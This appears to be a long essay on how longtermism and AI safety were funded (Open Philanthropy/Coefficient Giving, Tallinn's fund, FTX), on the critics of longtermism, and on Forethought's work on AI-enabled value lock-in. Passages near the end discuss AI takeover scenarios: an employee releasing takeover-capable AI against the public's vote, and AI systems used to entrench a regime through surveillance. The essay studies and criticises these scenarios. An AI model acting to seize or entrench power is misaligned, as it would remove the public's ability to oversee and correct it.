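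Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, quotes Karnofsky's 2016 view that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. AI still remained a modest part of Open Philanthropy's giving for years. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, an outside tally last updated in January 2025, attributes about $336 million to AI safety, or 12% of the $2.8 billion given since 2017.

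Open Philanthropy's budget depended heavily on the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company, because Moskovitz held much of his wealth in it. The money available to Open Philanthropy fell by about half during 2022 and later recovered half of the loss.

Coefficient Giving's 2026 update, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, gives the recent sums, which are commitments. Some grants run for several years, so recipients get part of the money later.

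| Committed to | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, thinks the organisation spent too slowly on technical AI safety in 2024. It had struggled to hire senior specialists and had been disappointed by the results of its earlier grants. In March 2026, its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. But in August alone, the organisation committed $352 million to AI safety, about as much as in all of 2025. Its staff now expected transformative AI sooner and wanted research groups to grow before a possible wave of new donors arrived.

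A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, supports Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

Outside estimates differ. The tally mentioned above found only $63.6 million for AI safety in 2024, but it probably used a narrower definition, and it relied on a public database that Berger called an increasingly inaccurate picture of the work.

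### What two grants bought

Open Philanthropy gave the Global Priorities Institute £2.4 million, which followed earlier support in February 2023 and helped to keep the institute open. The institute has since closed, but philosophers still argue about its papers for and against strong longtermism. Nobody can say whether those papers reduced existential risk, or by how much.

In 2019, Open Philanthropy made a first grant of $250,000 to a training programme for AI safety researchers, now called MATS. It was then a side project of some students linked to a Stanford group on existential risk. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, accepts 4–7% of applicants and reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time on AI safety and security.

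Berger presents MATS as evidence that early grants grow in value. The 80% figure does not show how many of these people would have entered the field anyway, since applicants are already interested in the career and the programme is highly selective. Even so, $250,000 was a small price for helping to start an organisation that became one of the field's main sources of recruits.

### Tallinn, Musk and the Long-Term Future Fund

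Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, provides most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began in 2019. Several recommenders estimate how much good the next dollar would do at each applicant. Software combines their estimates into a proposed division of the money, and the donors make the final decision. The method favours a project that one recommender strongly supports over one that all of them like mildly. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* counts about $34 million for 89 organisations in 2025, with 86% going to AI. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest published in 2026, Tallinn's priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches.

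The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. It mostly supports individuals and new projects. Its median AI safety grant was about $25,000, compared with $100,000 at Tallinn's fund and $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. In 2023 it made grants worth $6.67 million, about two-thirds of them for AI safety.

The Long-Term Future Fund has given researchers only limited independence from the largest donor, Open Philanthropy, which supplied about 40% of the fund's money in 2022. *Observations on the Funding Landscape of EA and AI Safety* repeats a fund manager's September 2023 warning that the fund was $450,000 a month short. The 2026 digest puts the fund's giving at only about $3 million a year.

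Elon Musk gave early but did not become a regular supporter. In January 2015 he promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for its first round of grants. That December he and other backers announced $1 billion for OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. OpenAI later said the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, which together is about a seventh of the amount announced.

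### Sam Bankman-Fried and the Future Fund

The largest promises came from Sam Bankman-Fried, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) traces his ties to the movement to a 2012 lunch with William MacAskill. Émile Torres, who wrote the history of existential-risk research with Beard, is now one of effective altruism's fiercest opponents. In Torres's account, MacAskill persuaded Bankman-Fried to "earn to give", or take a well-paid job in order to donate more. Bankman-Fried joined a Wall Street trading firm, then worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and later founded a cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research, and the exchange FTX.

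In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Nick Beckstead, who had argued in his dissertation for shaping the far future, ran it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit and Ketan Ramakrishnan worked with him, and MacAskill was an adviser. The team hoped to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. By the end of June the fund had committed about $132 million. Roughly $32 million went to AI safety projects between February and August, according to an outside estimate.

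The prospect of so much money led other donors to relax their standards. Open Philanthropy agreed to help buy Wytham Abbey, a large house near Oxford, for conferences and retreats. Torres gives the price as $18.5 million. Berger, then joint chief executive, later wrote that he should have objected. He had not foreseen that people would mock the house as an "effective altruist castle" and that the mockery would harm organisations uninvolved in the purchase. After FTX failed, Open Philanthropy asked Effective Ventures, the charity that owned the house, to sell it.

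### The collapse, and what leaders had heard

In early November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX, which could not pay them because Alameda had been using the money. On 10 November the Future Fund's staff and MacAskill resigned, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

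Some organisations had hired staff or made plans expecting grants that never arrived. Others had to return money they had received, because a bankrupt company's creditors can often reclaim its recent payments. Effective Ventures, which then included the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to pay back about $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX in 2022.

The loss of expected money was much larger, and *Observations on the Funding Landscape of EA and AI Safety* puts it at several hundred million dollars a year. Open Philanthropy, which had never taken money from FTX, helped some of the groups that had lost funding. Early in 2023 it ended a pause on new funding commitments for work to reduce catastrophic risks, because the Future Fund's disappearance had left better projects without a funder. But it also raised its standard for such projects.

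*Time* magazine reported in March 2023 that people who had left Alameda in 2018 had warned leading effective altruists, including MacAskill and Beckstead, that Bankman-Fried was dishonest and negligent. They had complained about how he ran the trading firm, and none told the magazine they had expected fraud on this scale. Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate, and Mintz found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known of the fraud. Effective Ventures did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers dealt with the earlier warnings.

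As FTX failed, MacAskill wrote that he was ashamed if the goodwill attached to his ideas had helped to hide a fraud. Torres accuses him and others of deliberately spreading a false story that Bankman-Fried lived modestly. Bankman-Fried did live in a $35 million penthouse, but that does not show that MacAskill meant to mislead anyone.

The public evidence points more to poor judgement than to complicity. In early 2022, according to Torres, MacAskill was still encouraging Musk to buy Twitter with Bankman-Fried. Anyone who had heard the 2018 complaints had good reason to look more closely at Bankman-Fried before recommending him to others. Karnofsky saw a related danger shortly before the collapse, when he wrote that it would be a mistake to embrace the movement's ideas "without limits or reservations".

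### A new name and new donors

On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that the organisation had worked for most of its history as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", and that many people thought the two were the same. It now wanted to advise many donors, so it turned each of its programmes into a fund that others could support.

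The name Open Philanthropy had also stood for unusual openness. In 2014 the staff published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but they found this impractical as the organisation grew. Each of the new funds now has its own page of featured grants instead of one central database, which makes it harder for outsiders to track the grants at a time when the amounts are rising.

Donors other than Good Ventures provided about 15% of the funding in 2024. In 2025 they gave more than $200 million out of over $1 billion, so Moskovitz and Tuna still supplied roughly four-fifths.

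The next large source of money may be Anthropic, an AI company with long-standing ties to effective altruism. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that all its co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company had promised to match. But the shares may fall in value, their owners may sell them slowly, and such pledges do not require the money to go to work on existential risk. Coefficient Giving is planning for a wave of new donations but says it does not know how much will arrive or when.

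*Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an editorial from *The Economist* reprinted in the *Hindustan Times*, predicts that effective altruists enriched by AI will direct billions of dollars to their causes. Torres expects a public sale of Anthropic's shares to have the same result, and thinks this should worry everyone.

People who profit from an AI company have a clear conflict of interest when they also pay for research into whether its products are safe. Funders of this research already have ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy once gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined that company in 2025. Tallinn was one of Anthropic's first major investors. Donors with such a stake may still support honest research, but the public has good reason to want some of the money to come from people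 without one.

### Whether one large funder narrows the debate

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* publishes best guesses of how much the main donors give to AI safety. By its figures, Coefficient gave $400 million of about $550 million in 2025, or nearly three-quarters. If every forecast for 2026 comes true, Coefficient will give $1 billion of about $1.8 billion, or 56%. The totals leave out what governments and AI companies spend directly, and they count some money twice.

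The sources of funding have changed less than the fall in Coefficient's share suggests. The second-largest source is Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. It received $15.2 million for its own running costs on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, as Good Ventures' *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (October 2024)* (2024) records. The third is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI.

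When AI entered political debate in 2023, critics complained that Open Philanthropy had too much influence over it. Open Philanthropy welcomed the questions and replied that it wanted more funders in the field and that its grantees disagreed deeply with each other. As an example, it cited two groups it had supported. One found that language models could help people with little training develop new pathogens, and the other, at the research organisation RAND, found that current models did not increase the risk.

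This is evidence that the funder will pay for unwelcome results, and so is its support for an institute that employed David Thorstad. But the two groups disagreed about the size of a danger that both thought worth studying. A large funder could more easily narrow the debate by deciding which dangers researchers study.

There are signs that the range of subjects has narrowed. In the discussion of *Historical EA Funding Data 2025 Update*, one commenter says that ALLFED, which works on emergency food supplies, has had to make severe cuts, and that the existential-risk centre in Cambridge and Seth Baum's institute have also shrunk. All three study how different disasters could damage the systems people depend on. The post's author replied that Open Philanthropy's grants for risks other than AI had stayed roughly level, although this count leaves out Tallinn's fund and the Long-Term Future Fund.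 The three groups' difficulties may therefore have other causes, and a few examples cannot show how the whole field has changed.

Accounts from Tuna and Berger suggest that the staff persuaded the donors to concentrate on AI. Tuna told Stanford PACS that for most of her time in philanthropy her heart was in global health, and that the pace of AI progress and her trust in colleagues changed her mind. Berger was also sceptical at first. The staff's role reduces the worry about a billionaire's whims, but it means that a small group of grantmakers shaped how a very large sum was spent.

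Berger acknowledged one version of the problem in his letter of March 2026, when he warned against funders who think they have all the answers and treat grantees "almost like subcontractors". The risk grows as Coefficient approves grants faster and starts more organisations itself. Researchers it turns down have few other places to apply, and may avoid subjects that its staff seem to dislike even if nobody asks them to. Tallinn offers an alternative to people who want strict legal limits on AI, but his fund expects to give only about $30 million in 2026, or 3% of what Coefficient plans to commit to AI safety.

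## Social and political critics, 2021 to 2026

By 2021 a few donors were paying for most research on existential risk, and some researchers had begun to ask who had authorised people in the field to speak for humanity. Over the next five years, left-wing academics, the Trump administration and a leading advocate of AI safety all attacked longtermism or the movement behind it. Their objections variously concern longtermism's ethics, the people who believe in it, and the power those people have gained. These are separate questions, but critics often raise them together.

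### Whose values define the risk

Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, of the existential-risk centre in Cambridge, published "Democratising Risk" in December 2021. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the field since Bostrom's early papers. This approach combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the theory that we should bring about as much wellbeing as possible. They think that few people share these views but that the field's definitions depend on them. Bostrom's original definition, for example, counts even a fair and sustainable society as an existential catastrophe if its technology never advances much.

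Cremer and Kemp's evidence that this is a minority ethics is suggestive. In a survey they cite, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results, and total utilitarians are only part of that family. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men, with a median age in the early thirties. Nobody had surveyed the general public about all three views together. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view can be true, but they object to letting one small group's ethics determine which dangers everyone else should worry about.

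Toby Ord had tried to avoid the problem in *The Precipice* by not defining humanity's "potential". He proposed that people first make themselves safe and then take as long as they need to decide what future they want, a period he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can protect humanity's potential without some idea of what it is. Ord counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe, but people who value freedom or equality more than technology might disagree. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum answered that nearly half of all children would die young in a world without industry, which is a strong reply because people don't have to be utilitarians to dread such a world.

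Cremer and Kemp suggest studying extinction separately, since almost everyone wants to avoid it. Scientists would investigate what might kill everyone, while philosophers would debate how bad that would be and which kinds of society are worth wanting. The press often reports Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of extinction, although it also covers permanent collapse and dictatorship. Studying extinction separately would help prevent this mistake. Policy would still depend on values, because a government deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction must judge how bad it would be.

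Cremer and Kemp also want assemblies of ordinary citizens to approve the field's policy recommendations. They cite research in which diverse groups solved problems more accurately than less diverse groups whose members were individually more accurate. Future people cannot attend, so an assembly of the living may neglect them, a difficulty that commenters said the paper ignores. But Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit argument suggests that living voters already have good reason to spend far more on preventing catastrophes, so democratic control and safety need not conflict much in practice.

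Cremer and Kemp also ask why the field so rarely proposed stopping a dangerous technology. They suspect that many authors thought technological progress was inevitable, and they offer the 1976 treaty against military weather modification as a counterexample. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute have since campaigned for bans on superintelligence, so part of the field has moved closer to Cremer and Kemp's position. But AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decision-making, still warns readers in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) not to treat superintelligence as inevitable.

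### How the field received the paper

Cremer announced the paper in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The paper was in its 28th version, and more than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. Cremer and Kemp said they had "lost sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over it. According to the post, some senior scholars tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared that funders would take offence. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified, but that a field where people have such fears is "neither free nor fair".

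Several funders replied in the discussion. William MacAskill apologised for what the two had been through and offered to help fund detailed criticism of effective altruism or longtermism. A grantmaker who signed as Nick said that publishing such criticism would not count against anyone in his decisions. Another commenter wrote that whoever had warned of angry funders did not speak for Open Philanthropy. Other readers thought the paper's quality explained the hostility. One called it poorly argued because it covered too many subjects and often asserted claims it needed to defend.

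The post names none of the people who allegedly tried to stop the paper, so outsiders can't check the most serious charge. The funders' assurances are some evidence that they would not have retaliated, but people may censor themselves even when a funder means them no harm. Several effective altruists thanked Cremer and Kemp privately and asked not to be named. One commenter argued that funders can legitimately stop supporting people who repeatedly make bad arguments. That is true, but in a field with one dominant funder, the same few people decide both which arguments are bad and who gets paid. Still, the paper was not shut out of the field, since a later version became the second chapter of a 2024 anthology on global risk, directly after Beard and Torres's history.

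### Present harm for the sake of a vast future

Émile Torres, a former contributor to the field, argued in "Against Longtermism" (*Aeon*, October 2021) that longtermism could make enormous harm to living people seem acceptable. In 2002 Bostrom had written that, from the perspective of humanity as a whole, even the worst disasters so far were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Beard and Torres took the title of their history from this line.

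Bostrom's smaller calculation of 2013 shows how the danger could arise. He valued a reduction in existential risk of a millionth of a percentage point at 100 million lives. If a government believed it could achieve this reduction by killing a million people, and counted only lives, it would conclude that the reduction was worth a hundred times the lives lost.

Greaves and MacAskill answer that moral rules against killing may be close to absolute. That protects people from longtermists who accept such rules, but a strict utilitarian does not. A strict utilitarian can still argue that people who believe an atrocity will save the world are almost always wrong, so a policy of never committing one has the best results. This is sensible advice, but it depends on leaders doubting their own forecasts, which frightened leaders may not do.

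Cremer and Kemp think the theory is open to misuse whatever its authors intend, and point out that Marx did not mean to justify Stalin. They are especially worried by Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which considers what would happen if someone invented a technology that let small groups destroy civilisation. One defence Bostrom discusses is for everyone to wear a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that lets officials watch for dangerous behaviour. He was describing what such a world might need, and did not recommend freedom tags for the present one. Cremer and Kemp reply that he published in a policy journal and listed policy implications, which an aspiring autocrat could quote.

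Some historical evidence supports Cremer and Kemp. The threat of nuclear war led the United States to let one person order a nuclear attack and to surround its weapons with secrecy. They also cite a study in which natural disasters killed more people where governments had more emergency powers, even after controlling for the disaster's severity. That is a correlation, and countries that rely on emergency powers may govern badly in other ways.

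The evidence against longtermists comes mostly from their writing, not from atrocities they have committed. Neglect is a more realistic harm, because a donor can strictly follow rules against killing and still stop paying for bed nets that save children from malaria in order to fund AI safety. Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, has answered that reducing poverty and educating people is about as likely to improve the long-term future as anything else, and does good even if it doesn't. Greaves and MacAskill's estimates imply that he is wrong about the first point, but those estimates depend on guesses that Thorstad and Tarsney have questioned.

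### TESCREAL and the charge of eugenics

Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the DAIR institute after leaving Google, later placed longtermism in a larger family of ideas. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for this family in 2023 and developed the concept in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. According to DAIR's *TESCREAL*, the letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was a libertarian form of transhumanism that began in the 1980s. Singularitarians look forward to machine superintelligence, and cosmists want intelligent life to spread through the universe and remake it. The rationalists are the community that grew up around LessWrong.

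Gebru and Torres wanted to explain why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* also raises this question. They argue that the seven movements share members, donors and ideals, and inherited the aim of creating superior beings from early twentieth-century eugenics. Their clearest example of the link to eugenics is Julian Huxley, the biologist who made the word "transhumanism" known in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. They also object that a system meant to do everything has no defined use for engineers to test it against, and would prefer companies to build systems for specific tasks.

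In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, an essay for Truthdig, Torres adds that people who want to speed up AI development and people who fear it have common origins. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute fits this account well, since it has belonged to both camps.

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, goes further and calls the movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". She quotes a 2002 appeal in which Yudkowsky's institute asked whether a small donation could do more good anywhere else. Aubrey de Grey, who wants to cure ageing, argued that more than 100,000 people a day die of causes that hardly affect the young, so his research would save more lives than feeding the hungry. Transhumanists were therefore comparing charities by lives saved several years before Giving What We Can existed. This doesn't prove that they planted the idea, because Singer had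 long made similar comparisons, and Ord and MacAskill spent their first years raising money to fight poverty. Many effective altruists have also published objections to transhumanism, which would be odd if the movement were a front for it.

The transhumanists James Hughes, a former director of the World Transhumanist Association, and Eli Sennesh argued in 2023 that the TESCREAL account of longtermism's history resembles a conspiracy theory and ignores left-wing futurists. Gleiberman's own research partly supports Hughes, as it shows that in 2002 he urged transhumanists to abandon their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and accept that governments must make new technologies safe and share them fairly. She interprets his appeal as rebranding, but it was also one side of a real political disagreement.

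In its guide to the 2024 paper, Globaia stresses that not everyone associated with the seven movements holds all the views described, and that the claim is about the ideologies driving the race to build general AI. This claim is easier to defend than one about every member, but profit and military rivalry could explain much of the race without any shared ideology.

A shared origin is also weak evidence about whether an idea is right. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also helped to invent modern statistics, and researchers don't reject correlation for that reason. The charge is more serious if the old aims survive. Defenders of human enhancement say they want parents and patients to choose freely, whereas the eugenicists supported forced sterilisation. Critics answer that free choices could still produce what Cremer and Kemp call a "biological caste system" if only the rich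 can afford to enhance their children.

### Bostrom's email

The charge of racism became more personal on 9 January 2023, when Bostrom published an email he had sent to a mailing list for Extropians in 1996. In it he used a racial slur and wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He said he released the email himself because he had heard that someone was searching the list's archive for embarrassing material.

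Bostrom called the email disgusting, apologised, and said it did not represent his views then or now. He also wrote that unequal access to education, food and health care is deeply unfair and can affect people's abilities. He said he was not an expert on whether genes contribute to differences between groups and would leave the question to others. Many readers thought this refusal spoiled the apology. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words and said that all people count equally, while some members of the movement defended him for declining to claim knowledge he lacked. Oxford later investigated and cleared him.

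A founder of the field apologised for a racist email he once wrote, and the philosopher Alice Crary describes the apology as itself racist in a note to her *Radical Philosophy* article *The toxic ideology of longtermism*. The email is a reason to examine closely what he says about enhancing human intelligence, but not to doubt that an engineered pandemic could kill billions of people. Crary says that her main objections do not concern the movement's membership or such statements.

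### Social structure and present injustice

Crary objects that longtermists and other effective altruists reason by trying to look at the world from no particular position and comparing amounts of wellbeing across space, species and time. This can work for a single intervention such as a vaccine, but she thinks it cannot reveal why some groups are poor or in danger in the first place, because that requires understanding their history and the institutions that keep harming them. She also thinks the abstract question of whether extra happy people make the world better is incoherent, so she would abandon the puzzles Parfit left.

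Climate change is Crary's main example. MacAskill guesses that some people would survive 15°C of warming, and Ord writes that 13°C would be an unprecedented calamity but not an existential catastrophe. Crary argues that asking whether anyone would survive distracts from the people already dying or losing their homes, many of them from groups left vulnerable by past injustice. She complains that MacAskill and Ord discuss clean energy and agreements to cut emissions but hardly consider changing the economic system, which she thinks helps explain why billionaires like their work.

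Crary also finds a "racist strain" in longtermism and cites Nick Beckstead's remark about the value of saving lives in rich countries. Beckstead later added a note to his dissertation saying that lives in rich countries are not intrinsically more valuable and that public health should generally put worse-off countries first. Crary replies that he has not withdrawn the reasoning that led to the remark.

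Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer have given the best answer to her argument about method. An effective altruist can in principle judge the results of a social movement, and can use evidence from sociology and political theory. MacAskill tries to do this in his study of the campaign against slavery. Open Philanthropy also funded criminal justice reform in the United States for years. In 2021 it turned that programme into a separate organisation, partly because it expected other grants to do more good per dollar.

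The same funder has committed hundreds of millions of dollars to AI safety, where nobody can measure the results reliably, which counts against the objection that such comparisons will always favour whatever is easy to measure. If its staff can rely on judgement there, they could do so for movements against injustice. The small share that such movements receive therefore seems to reflect the funder's priorities more than a limit of its method, and Crary may still be right that those priorities are wrong.

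### Washington and *The Economist*

By 2026 the movement had powerful opponents on the right as well. According to an Economist editorial in the Hindustan Times, the Pentagon promised that the United States "will NEVER be an effective-altruist country", the secretary of war spoke of "defective altruism", and others in the Trump administration called the philosophy "dystopian". The administration feared that effective altruists would hold back AI, and it had quarrelled with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for some purposes.

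These are insults, and they don't identify a mistake in anyone's reasoning. They also conflict with the attack from the left, since Gebru and Torres blame the movement for the race to build general AI, while the administration blames it for trying to slow AI down. Both complaints have some basis. *The Economist* notes that effective altruists helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic because they thought people who understood the dangers should control the technology, and that they probably sped up its development by adding competitors.

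*The Economist* judged in October 2026 that the movement was "admirable, but dangerous". It praised the charitable work and the early warnings about AI, and noted that recent safety incidents had come to resemble some of those warnings. It gave three reasons for distrust. Nobody can weigh the interests of billions of people, present and future, without huge margins of error. Extinction is so bad that even a small chance of it can outweigh every present concern. And people who add up the interests of billions may forget the dignity of each individual.

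The first two reasons are close to objections that philosophers at the Global Priorities Institute had already made in more detail. The editorial illustrates the third with the French Revolution and Lenin, though it concedes that effective altruists are unlikely to bring back the guillotine. Its more practical concern is that some effective altruists believe only they can be trusted with AI. Longtermists worry that a powerful machine might pursue a single mistaken goal, and the editorial points out that a small group of people could do the same.

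### Whether utilitarians would risk human extinction

A surprising criticism came from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and had spent years warning that AI might cause human extinction. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) argues that utilitarians inside AI companies add to that danger. If only total wellbeing matters, and AI systems can be happy, a universe full of happy machines may be better than one that people control. Bostrom's definition of existential risk is compatible with this conclusion, because it refers to Earth-originating intelligent life rather than human beings.

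Hendrycks does not claim that the people he has in mind want humanity to die out. He imagines that the public votes to keep humans in charge of AI. A utilitarian employee who thought this would prevent a far better future might release systems capable of taking over, and accept some risk that everyone would die. Suppose that permanent human control is worth 1 unit, and that handing over power has a 10% chance of creating a future worth 1,000 and a 90% chance of ending everything. The gamble is worth

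0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100 units,

so someone who simply maximised expected total wellbeing would choose it.

However, the same theory usually recommends waiting. By Bostrom's reasoning in "Astronomical Waste", even a small reduction in existential risk is worth a very long delay. A consistent utilitarian would therefore keep people in charge while researchers reduced the risk, unless human control was about to become permanent. Hendrycks says that utilitarians describe a decision to keep humans in charge as a form of "lock-in". He and the utilitarians therefore disagree mainly about whether such a decision could later be reversed.

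Hendrycks's evidence about the people is weaker than his argument about the theory. He cites a single estimate, by the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch, that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. He also lists friendships, marriages and former jobs that connect AI companies with effective altruism, but a connection to the movement doesn't show what someone would do in a crisis. He quotes Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, as saying that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. As Hendrycks acknowledges, Davidson was comparing AI control with rule by a single person, not with democracy.

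Effective altruists answered in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a discussion on their forum. One commenter said that the movement is "almost obsessively" concerned with preventing extinction. Utilitarians may also doubt that machines can be happy, or think that many would be miserable. The same commenter complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its conclusions, as slave owners might once have done. Another pointed out that even someone who wanted happy machines to replace us would first need to solve alignment, because a misaligned system would not aim at anyone's wellbeing.

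Hendrycks's alternative is Eigenism, the theory that we should care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected to them. This explains why parents may put their children first. But one critic in the discussion feared that it would also excuse nationalism and racism, which Hendrycks denies. The critic also said that the paper on Eigenism gives a family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined.

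His political proposal is troubling too. Once AI can do most AI research, he would like the government to block the influence of utilitarians within the companies. Officials would then have to decide which moral beliefs disqualify someone from important work. The Trump administration's hostility to effective altruism suggests how easily a government could use that power against people who merely opposed its policies. Cremer and Kemp had warned that governments use fear of catastrophe to justify exceptional measures like this.

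### Which objections would stand alone

The objection to unaccountable influence does not depend on the others. Even if longtermist ethics were correct and every longtermist were honest, it would still be dangerous for a few donors, advisers and company employees to decide which risks everyone else must run. They might be wrong about the facts, and the people affected would have no way to overrule them. The same objection applies to a small group with any other philosophy, including Hendrycks's. It fails only if the group has little power or answers to someone.

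The ethical objections would also remain if longtermists had done nothing wrong and had no power, though they would then matter mainly to philosophers. They apply much more to the total view and strong longtermism than to the claim that the future is one priority among several. Someone who wants to prevent a pandemic or an AI takeover for the sake of people alive today can accept nearly everything Torres and Hendrycks say about the dangers of adding up future happiness. Crary's objection is broader because it also applies to attempts to maximise the wellbeing of the living.

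Objections to the people involved are the weakest when taken alone. Bostrom's email and Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud do not show that any argument about the future is mistaken. They matter more when someone asks the public to trust a small group's judgement, because people then need to know how that group treats others and how well it handles its own members' misconduct.

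## MacAskill, Forethought and the turn to advanced AI, 2022 to 2026

Between 2022 and 2026, most of longtermism's leading advocates moved their work to advanced AI. After years of arguing that the far future matters, they began asking how AI might affect it and how people could influence the result. When William MacAskill returned to the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, host Rob Wiblin said that MacAskill had "really reoriented" his work since his last visit. Much of the new research depends on the claim that AI could keep one set of values in place for millions of years.

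### How AI could preserve one set of values

Holden Karnofsky's case for the most important century had also depended on this claim, though he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made a much fuller argument in 2022 in *AGI and Lock-in*, a report that MacAskill's organisation, Forethought, later published. They assume that someone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They discuss what would then be feasible, and say little about what is likely.

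The first step is to record the values. The authors of a written constitution cannot foresee every case, and nobody can question them after they die. But a government could teach an AI system its values in great detail, store the system, and later start up a copy to ask for a ruling. Errors in storage are easy to control. Suppose that each stored copy has an independent 1% chance of getting a particular item wrong. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance of a wrong answer is

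3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or 0.03%. With five copies it is about 0.001%. If the copies are on different continents, no local disaster can destroy them all.

The second step is to keep the working AI systems loyal. A system that acts in the world has to learn, and learning might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting systems often and having less experienced copies supervise them. For an important decision, officials could start several fresh copies of the original system, brief each one differently, and follow the majority. If some argument kept changing the systems' goals, a government that was fearful enough could suppress it, or in the extreme case stop all philosophy and new technology.

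The third step is to defend the institution. Finnveden and colleagues suppose that it already has more military and economic power than anyone else. Loyal AI systems would replace the soldiers and officials whose support past rulers needed, so those people could no longer end the regime by changing sides. At most, the institution would need one AI guard for each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computers that, on a rough estimate, matched a human brain. Watching eight billion people day and night would have cost

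8 billion × 8,760 hours × $10 ≈ $700 trillion a year,

or about seven times world output. However, the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. At the fastest of those rates, the bill would be a little over $2 trillion after ten years. Finnveden and colleagues think far less surveillance would probably be enough.

They consider the second step the least certain, because they cannot show that they have found every way an AI system's values might drift. Nobody yet knows how to align AGI, but they argue that if alignment fails, misaligned AI will probably rule the world, so ordinary politics would not return. They are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, since a completely stagnant society could achieve it. Over longer periods, an alien civilisation might interfere.

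A larger doubt is whether what is feasible will actually happen. The argument assumes a power that dominates the world and wants to fix its values, but rival states may never let one emerge. Some of the historical evidence is also mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that the death of leaders was the main cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer if people did not age. Most dictators apparently lose power for other reasons, so a ruler would need the loyal AI systems as well as a longer life to stay in power.

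### Forethought's origin and aims

MacAskill's organisation grew out of the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, which had run fellowship programmes. In mid-2024, shortly after Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, he started a new research group with Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. They wound down the fellowships and kept mainly the foundation's legal and administrative structure. They considered some 500 names before deciding to keep "Forethought". The group announced itself in March 2025 with about a year's funding from two wealthy donors it did not name.

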